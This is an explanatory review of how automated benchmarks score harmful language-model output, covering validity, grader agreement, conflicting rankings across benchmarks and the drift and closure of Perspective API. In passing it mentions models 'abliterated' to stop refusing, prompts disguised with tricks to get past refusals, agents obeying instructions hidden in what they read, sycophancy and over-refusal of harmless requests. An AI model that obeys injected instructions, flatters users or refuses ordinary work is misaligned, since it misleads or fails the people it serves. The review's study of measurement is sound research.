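# How well automated benchmarks measure harmful language model outputs across languages, cultures and time

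## What is an automated harm benchmark, and what would make its score valid?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Developers, auditors and regulators want to know how often a model writes something harmful, such as abuse of a minority or instructions for building a weapon. People can't read enough answers to measure this by hand, so researchers build automated harm benchmarks. A harm benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts and a program that grades the model's answers for harmfulness. Averaging the grades gives a single score.

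Companies cite these scores in the documents they publish with new models, and auditors use them when they advise for or against a release (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and compared ten leading models, and found no single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently across those models.

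Harm is harder to score than arithmetic because there is often no objective label for whether an answer is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that a grader has to infer harmfulness from signs, such as compliance with a malicious request, usable detail, or an open breach of a policy. The benchmark's score therefore depends on which signs someone chooses.

### From an idea of harm to a number

Two benchmarks show the steps. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) studied early models that continued whatever text they received. Its general idea of harm was toxic language. It took its written definition from Perspective API, a commercial classifier for online comments. Under that definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation.

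Gehman and colleagues collected English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, of which about 22,000 were toxic (scoring at least 0.5) and about 77,000 were non-toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Perspective gave every continuation a score between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the probability that the text is toxic.

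Two metrics summarize the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, that prompt contributes a score of 0.8 to the first metric and counts toward the share in the second.

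On non-toxic prompts GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50. The second figure means that about half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to produce that result, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. Scores therefore depend on the number of continuations. With no prompt at all, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) still describes the benchmark as the accepted standard for toxicity, although Perspective is about to close.

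Later models follow instructions, so concern shifted to people who ask them for harmful help. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. They used it as a guide to write 510 harmful requests by hand, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, in categories ranging from cybercrime to harassment. They wanted requests that "most reasonable people" would not want a public model to fulfil, and they removed or rewrote those with common innocent uses, such as a request for an encryption function, which could come from a security engineer as easily as from a criminal.

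HarmBench sends the model under test a request, either as written or, in other modes, disguised. For most requests, the grader is a smaller language model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the job. It takes the request and the answer and returns 1 if the model under test did what the request described, and 0 if not. The benchmark's score is an unsafe rate, the share of the model's answers that the grader labels harmful by returning 1.

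Under the written criteria, a clear attempt at the requested harm counts as a success even if it doesn't work, so a program for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if its code has bugs. This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness from its skill. An answer that only discusses the request does not count, nor does one that is harmful in some unrelated way. For the 100 copyright requests, however, a different program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, and an attempt is not enough. The benchmark therefore defines success in two ways, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute the low success rates on copyright requests to the stricter rule.

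A scorer includes the grading model, its instructions, the scale, and the threshold at which an answer counts as "harmful". On a set of answers that people had labelled, an older method that mainly looks for refusals agreed with the human labels 70% of the time, GPT-4 with an earlier set of instructions 88%, and HarmBench's own grader 93%. The permitted length of an answer could also change success rates by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching methods.

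### Four levels between harm and a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that helps to locate such choices. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word like "harm". The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could find in a text. The instrument consists of the classifiers, guidelines for human labellers, scoring rules and averaging procedures used to apply that definition. The measurement is the resulting number.

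Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team might first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It would then list linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decide to add up the occurrences. At this point the team has only written a definition. It then decides who or what will count the patterns: sociolinguists, members of the groups, paid online workers, or a classifier.

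The two harm benchmarks fit the same scheme.

| Level | RealToxicityPrompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Toxic language in all its senses | Malicious use of language models in all its senses |
| Systematized concept | A rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment, likely to make people leave a discussion | For most requests, a clear attempt at something that breaks laws or widely held norms |
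| Instrument | Half-sentences, 25 continuations each, Perspective's scores, the 0.5 threshold, two formulas | Written requests, grading criteria, the Llama 2 grader, the copyright check, one average |
| Measurement | For GPT-3, a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts | For a given model, the share of answers graded 1 |

The table counts the prompts as part of the instrument, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell do. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of data as sampling, separate from the instrument. Including the prompts seems more natural for a benchmark, since they come packaged with the grader.

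Separating the levels makes it clear what kind of disagreement people are having. Someone with a disability may object that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". That is an objection to the definition, so a more accurate classifier would not answer it. If a bug drops one of the patterns from the sum, the instrument is at fault and a programmer can fix it. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves outsiders with no definition to dispute.

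RealToxicityPrompts comes close to that, because it adopted its definition of toxicity along with its classifier, Perspective. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, where a rude remark can drive somebody out of a discussion. A model's continuation of half a sentence isn't part of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues tested how well Perspective transfers to model output. Three of them judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88%. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation with Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective was already less accurate on model output, which is what the benchmark grades.

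For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks of every kind. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" given as one example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

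### Validity belongs to a claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take this definition from educational and psychological testing and infer that a benchmark can be valid only with respect to a conclusion someone draws from it. The further a conclusion goes beyond what the test recorded, the more evidence it needs.

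Suppose a model answers 400 harmful requests and a grader marks 16 of the answers as harmful. The claim "the grader marked 4% of these answers as harmful" needs little more than an accurate record of the grading. The claim "this model is safe in English in 2026" also needs evidence that the requests resemble what people actually send, that the grader is right about the answers, and that the requests cover every important kind of harm. The claim "this model is safe" needs the same evidence for every language, every group of users and every later year. The 4% score may be good evidence for the first claim, partial evidence for the second and almost none for the third.

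*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes every evaluation as measuring an amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the imaginary model above, the amount is a share, the concept is attempted compliance, and the instances are answers to 400 requests that a few researchers wrote. There is a gap between this measurement and calling the model "safe", which is a claim about a different concept and a far larger population.

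Testing specialists use the word "construct" for an abstract property, such as safety, that nobody can observe directly. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that a score reflects its construct. Content validity means that the test covers what the construct includes. A list of harms without slurs, for example, would miss much demeaning text. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, and predictive validity means that it predicts related events outside the test. Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply track some other property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a failure of discriminant validity. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests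 did. A developer who cites high BBQ accuracy as proof of low bias may mostly be reporting that the model reasons well.

A rival school holds that validity belongs to the test rather than to claims about its scores. On this view, a test is valid if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. That standard is, if anything, harder for harm benchmarks to meet, because it assumes that a model contains a single property of harmfulness. It is also the claims that people act on. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and therefore carry heavier duties.

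### Reliability, and why 98% agreement can mean nothing

Reliability is narrower than validity. It is the extent to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. A scorer that marks answers as harmful only when they contain a swear word will give the same verdicts every time, but it will miss a politely worded recipe for poison. HarmBench has the model choose its most likely next token at every step, so a second run should give the same answers. This helps with comparisons between models, but it leaves out the variety that users see when a model samples its words at random.

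The usual way to check graders' reliability is to measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare, as the harmful label often is. For example, two graders might both label the same 98 out of 100 answers safe and disagree on the other two, with each grader flagging a different one as harmful. They would agree on 98% of the answers without ever agreeing that an answer was harmful.

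Cohen's kappa, for two graders, corrects for the agreement that their label frequencies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader labels 99% of the answers "safe". If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would choose "safe" for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the answers and "harmful" for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so chance agreement is 0.9802. The graders actually agree on 0.98 of the answers, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

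Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but counts disagreements: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of graders and with missing labels, and on ordered scales it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. In the example, alpha is about −0.005. Neither figure proves that the graders are incompetent, because they flagged only two answers between them. A better test of their agreement would need more harmful answers.

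Mazeika and colleagues checked their grader against human labels on about 600 answers that a classifier had split evenly between harmful and harmless. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so their 93.2% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.86, which is high. The grader may not do as well on a model that nearly always refuses. If it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers, it would raise about 69 false alarms among 1,000 answers of which 10 were harmful. Plain refusals are easy to grade, so the true number is probably lower, but a check on a balanced set cannot confirm this.

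### What can change while the test stays the same

Wallach and colleagues argue that evidence of validity from one context must be re-examined in the next, and a harm benchmark's context can change in at least four ways, one of which is the year. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of Perspective, and the number classed as toxic fell by about half.

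Another is the language. HarmBench's criteria count an answer only if it is in English or if English speakers can easily recognise it as harmful, so fluent criminal instructions in another language could pass as harmless. Culture matters too, because HarmBench appeals to "most reasonable people" to support a list developed from the policies of four American companies, and reasonable people elsewhere may draw the line differently. The last is the social setting, meaning who is speaking, to whom, in what relationship and for what purpose. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which classifiers overrated the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", which is not an insult whoever says it and is a statement of fact when a gay man says it.

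## Do harm benchmarks agree with one another even in English?

Two harm benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others that test something similar. Several teams have since made this comparison in English, on models from the same few years, so translation and outdated tests don't explain any disagreement they found.

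### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks that should agree because they all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They split each benchmark into its prompt set and its scorer, then paired every prompt set with every scorer. That gave 25 combinations, five of which are the benchmarks as released.

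The tests covered thirteen open models. Four were general-purpose models trained to follow instructions. Three were "abliterated" copies, altered so that they stop refusing. The other six were fine-tunes, which are models that have been trained further, in some cases for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that answer, so any difference between two scorers' unsafe rates for the same prompt set comes from the grading.

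| Benchmark | Grading model | What its scorer looks for | Average result on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An answer that raises ethical concern | 0.568 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that breaks a policy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.508 out of 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | An answer that is specific and convincing, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.211 |
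| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer to the question | 0.974 |

ForbiddenQuestions labels 97% of answers unsafe, mostly because of its scorer. On the same answers, the StrongREJECT scorer labeled about 45% unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. A scorer that labels nearly everything unsafe can't distinguish between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model rankings.

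Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varies when either the scorer or the prompts change. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scorer and 9.9 when they changed only the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), which is weak evidence, and they call it suggestive. The gap was widest among the abliterated and specialist models and narrower among the ordinary instruction-following ones, whose answers varied less.

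The JailbreakBench scorer's unsafe rates varied less across prompt sets than the StrongREJECT scorer's, with an average standard deviation of 0.056 against 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict demand for specific harmful details. Part of the difference may arise because a rate near 0.1 has less room to vary than a rate near 0.5. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts (0.197). Its makers kept the prompts that Perspective rated as highly toxic, which favours offensive wording over requests with a clearly harmful answer.

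Differences in strictness would matter little if they moved every model's rate up or down together, because a buyer choosing the safer of two models needs only their correct order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each combination, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest. The rankings changed little at either end. Google's Gemma 2 stayed between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models stayed between 1 and 4.

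The benchmarks disagreed about the models in the middle of the ranking. One finance model ranged over nine positions in a list of 13, and a medical model and a second finance model ranged over six each. Benchmarks are most needed for comparing models like these, since most people would already expect a model altered to stop refusing to refuse less.

### Agreement depends on the kind of harm

An overall ranking can also hide disagreement about particular harms. To check for this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. The method expresses convergent and discriminant validity as numbers researchers can compare.

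Each benchmark's prompts on hate, for example, produce a ranking of the 13 models. Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The convergent correlation for hate is the average over all pairs of benchmarks. The discriminant correlation compares a single benchmark's ranking on hate with its rankings on fraud, malware and every other category. If "hate" means the same thing across benchmarks, the convergent correlation should be higher than the discriminant one.

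| Kind of harm | Convergent (same harm, different benchmarks) | Discriminant (same benchmark, different harms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
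| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, margins that small are almost meaningless, as are the narrow margins by which illegal activity, malware and financial advice fail. The test is also hard to pass with this group of models because three of them had lost their ability to refuse. Almost any prompts about any harm would put those three near the unsafe end, which raises the discriminant correlations.

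The gaps are larger for hate, political campaigning and privacy, at 0.33 to 0.40. A model's rank on privacy depends more on the choice of benchmark than on what the privacy benchmarks have in common. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by label, and prompts under the same label may ask for different things. Their reading of the most disputed prompts also suggested such differences, as it pointed to requests on the border between discussing a harm and assisting it.

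Correlations based on only a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Two of the tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The table above uses 13 models, which is better than seven, but the second decimal place of any single figure is still not very reliable.

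The same study has the best evidence that harm tests can agree. It compared how 19 models ranked on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, and on StrongREJECT's prompts, which Wang and colleagues had disguised with three known tricks for getting past refusals. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, and their rankings correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for differences in the models' general knowledge. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

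### Tests that share a label

Desai and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with their 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "refusal", "bias" or "reasoning", and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety.

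The difference was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among earlier ones (0.21), so old, weak models do not explain it. Desai and colleagues decline to conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several properties that need not be correlated. In that case, each test could be a sound measure of a different property, and the mistake would be giving them all the same label.

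They also found that the format of two benchmarks' scoring predicted how similarly they ranked models better than the concept each was supposed to measure, with coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the answers (an LLM judge), its coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer had a positive effect. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models write freely. The findings held when they replaced the default judge on four benchmarks.

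Choosing a safe option from a list and refusing in one's own words may be different behaviours, so format may be more than a nuisance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same items with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The grading had to change too, from reading off a letter to using an LLM judge, so these increases can't be attributed to format alone.

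Safety benchmarks for AI agents are an extreme case of disagreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings were essentially unrelated. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm but the safest on AgentDojo, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but had the worst possible score on AgentDojo.

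This disagreement is to be expected. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and a model can resist those attacks but still help a user who openly asks for something criminal. It is a mistake to report a score for either behavior as "agent safety".

That error is easy to make when definitions are loose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and that 81% test only for risks their makers specified in advance. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and treat the counts as indicative. Still, the 81% figure suggests that two benchmarks could agree well and both miss the same unforeseen harm.

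### Inside a single score

A single benchmark can combine several properties in one number. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this in HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that averages five datasets into one safety score. Four of the five all seem to test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Three of those four no longer separate the models. Average pass rates on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest are between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passes almost every item. Researchers call such tests saturated. They may still be useful for weaker models, but they add nearly the same amount to each model's average among the 81 in the audit. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with RealToxicityPrompts, the older toxicity benchmark, and stopped collecting data on it.

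HarmBench was the exception, with a pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues used HELM's grades, which come from two LLM judges, and counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. This produced a table of 81 models by 398 items. If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, one number per model should be enough to predict which items that model passes.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes that idea exact. In its common form, the probability that a model passes an item is

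P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability (in this case its tendency to refuse), b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher and a is 1, it passes 73% of the time. Because each item has its own difficulty, researchers can use the theory to distinguish a hard item from one that measures something else. A version with several dimensions gives each model several abilities, such as one for each type of request.

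Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the table, fitted different versions to the rest and predicted the hidden cells. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. The best version with one ability per model scored 0.322. A version with three abilities, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, scored 0.258, and it did better in all five random splits of the data. The typical probability that the predictions gave to what actually happened rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's kinds of harm, did about equally well at 0.255, so the data reject a single dimension but don't establish how many are needed.

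Copyright results agree least with the others. Estimated ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on requests in context, but at only 0.451 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that memorization explains the gap, since a model that never memorized a song's lyrics will fail to reproduce them whether or not it would refuse. HarmBench's separate copyright check can't be the cause, because HELM's two judges grade the copyright items like all the others.

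Without the copyright items, a model with two abilities still outperforms a model with one in every split, but only narrowly (0.278 against 0.293). A sceptic could fairly argue that most of HarmBench is close to measuring one thing and that its makers should report copyright separately. Stewart and colleagues say that the remaining difference does not establish two distinct properties.

In their second test, Stewart and colleagues looked for differential item functioning, where two equally able groups perform differently on the same question. A maths problem about cricket, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, however good they are at maths. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. After matching the models on overall refusal, they found 13 items on which the two companies' models still differed by more than chance would explain.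 When they matched the models separately on refusal of direct, contextual and copyright requests, the number of such items fell to one.

The most likely explanation is that models with equal totals earned them on different items. The evidence is limited because models from the same company share much of their training, and because matching models on a narrower set of items can hide a real difference between companies. The result may also depend on HELM's judges, since the audit did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader.

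### Can a mixed score still rank models?

A defender of these scores can accept all of this and still argue that a score can be useful without measuring a single property. Doctors rate newborns by the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not vary together. Desai and colleagues raise this example as an objection to their own method. Stewart and colleagues concede that a score mixing several properties can still rank overall safety, and that a ranking is enough for some purposes.

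The reply is sound for coarse sorting. In the crossed experiment, the models at the top and bottom of the list stayed there under nearly every choice of prompts and scorer. Someone who wants to screen out models that help with almost any request can therefore use a mixed score with some confidence.

A single combined score works less well when a decision depends on the kind of failure. Suppose two models are tested on HarmBench's 398 items. The first refuses every direct and contextual request but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts. The second reproduces none of the texts and refuses every contextual request, but complies with 100 of the 199 direct requests, which include requests for help with cybercrime and chemical weapons. Both pass 298 items and score 75%, though a publisher would prefer the second model and a police force the first. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks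 they reviewed define what they measure as a composite. They advise measuring the parts separately, but accept that a combined score is useful when no single measure is adequate.

In the tests that Desai and colleagues ran, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score poorly on over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The average correlation between the two scores was −0.42. Averaging them can give the same middling result to a model that refuses nearly everything and to one that refuses almost nothing.

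Averaging also needs a rule for answers that fit neither label. HELM scores a safe answer 1, a harmful one 0 and anything in between 0.5. The middle group includes deflections, which neither refuse a harmful request nor fulfil it, often because the model didn't understand it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models and found that such ambiguous verdicts dominated.

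Suppose model A refuses 60% of harmful requests and fulfils 40%, while model B refuses 20%, deflects 70% and fulfils 10%. If a deflection earns half the credit of a refusal, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55, so A looks safer. A also leads, by 0.60 to 0.20, if deflections count as failures, but B leads by 0.90 to 0.60 if they count as safe. Shaik and colleagues saw real rankings change substantially in this way even though the models' answers stayed the same. The effect should be smaller for large models, which have better reading comprehension.

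A plain average gives every prompt equal weight, although some requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often that type appears in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% sexual content. Multiplying the failure rates by these frequencies gives roughly one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content.

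The calculation assumes that real requests fail as often as test prompts do, and it ignores that one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many explicit stories. Weighting by severity would address the second problem, but Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Unlike the Apgar score, which has fixed rules for grading and adding its five signs, harm benchmarks have no agreement on what to add up or how much each part should count.

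Gringras tested the reliability of a combined score using six leading models and four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal. A generalizability coefficient estimates how well differences between models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks of the same general kind, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as showing near-zero generalizability, but the October 2026 version doesn't support that, because the interval also includes high values. The four benchmarks also don't test how models respond to direct requests for harmful help. Gringras concludes that the uncertainty alone is a sufficient reason not to base a release decision on one combined score.

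## Does a score stay valid as time passes?

A developer who wants to show that a new model is safer than last year's needs both years' scores to measure the same thing. They may not, even if the benchmark's prompts are identical, because the grader may have changed, people may use words differently or object to different things, and the new model may have been trained on the prompts.

### How Perspective became the standard grader

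Perspective API, the classifier used in RealToxicityPrompts, is the best-documented case of a grader that changes over time. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that her team built it with conversations between people in mind. Researchers later used it to score the output of language models.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how Perspective became a standard. Perspective was free, responded in a tenth of a second, and carried Google's name. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. After RealToxicityPrompts and the Stanford suite HELM adopted it, later researchers had a reason to use it too, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to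 evaluate language models in 61 of them, to filter toxic text out of training data in 29, and to study online discussions in 50. Another 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, and 18 were critiques.

Perspective's popularity did not show that its scores were valid. Its public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled its training data could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were hidden, which suggests that those posts had been holding their attention. Jigsaw also scaled the score against a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike any ordinary discussion, so the score is not the simple probability it appears to be.

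### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to correct its biases and keep up with new slurs. Users could not go back to an older version or see which version they were using. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 under the original scores, which date from 2020 or earlier, to 11,676 under the new ones. They describe this as a 49% decrease, though the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

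Many of the largest score changes look like corrections. The score of a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club whose name contains an English sexual word, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score of the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also rated as toxic several prompts with inventive compound swear words that the old version had missed. These examples suggest that the newer version was more accurate, and that anyone who used it for all their models would have got more accurate results.

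Comparisons between scores from different dates became less reliable. HELM tested each model on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts and kept the scores from when the model joined its list, which had 37 models by April 2023. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved answers, the share of toxic answers changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore changed rank even though their own scores stayed the same.

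OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (first place being the least toxic) because its share of toxic answers fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small change moved it 12 places because the scores were so close together, with only 1.8 percentage points between the models in 17th and 34th place after the rescoring. The top of the list hardly changed, and was largely made up of models from Cohere, the company where Pozzobon and most of her colleagues worked. As in the comparisons between benchmarks, the order was least stable in the middle.

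Research on methods for making models less toxic has the same problem. Texts generated with one method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% at publication and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them a few months later. A new method that scored 28% under the later version of the grader would have seemed less toxic than UDDIA if compared with the published figure, even though UDDIA scored 23.6% under that same version.

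Rescoring only the answers creates a subtler error. Researchers also use Perspective's scores to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, and they report results for each group separately. When only the answers were rescored, the models looked less toxic than when the prompts were rescored too, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old labels kept thousands of mild prompts in the toxic group, where they lowered the average.

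### One tool for training and testing

Perspective's errors also affected the models it was used to evaluate. Google, DeepMind and others have used it to filter training data. If it wrongly scores harmless sentences as toxic because they mention a minority, the filter removes them, and a model trained on the remaining text writes fewer sentences like them. Perspective then gives that model's output a lower toxicity score. The developer takes this as a sign that the filter worked, and no step in the process would reveal the mistake.

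Some methods for controlling what a model writes are circular in the same way, because researchers trained them on texts that Perspective had labelled and then tested them with Perspective. Good results show that these methods produce text Perspective rates as less toxic, but the text is actually less toxic only where those ratings are right. Retraining Perspective does not fix this, because the old version's labels remain in the datasets and the models trained on them still reflect its judgements.

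Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for this self-reinforcing loop rests on their literature search and qualitative evidence. They did not measure how much of any model's improvement the loop explains. Measuring that would require an independent grader or a sample of human labels.

### After the closure

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and changes in its own mission. It stopped handling access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. From January 2027, nobody will be able to run RealToxicityPrompts as designed on a new model, or repeat an old test to check its result.

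Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through Perspective to preserve scores that would otherwise be lost. They released scores for 5.9 million texts with the date of each query, because Perspective provides no version number. Developers of a future classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's in mid-2026. The archive cannot be used to score new model outputs or to recreate the 2020 version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise using it only for historical comparison, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the underlying models.

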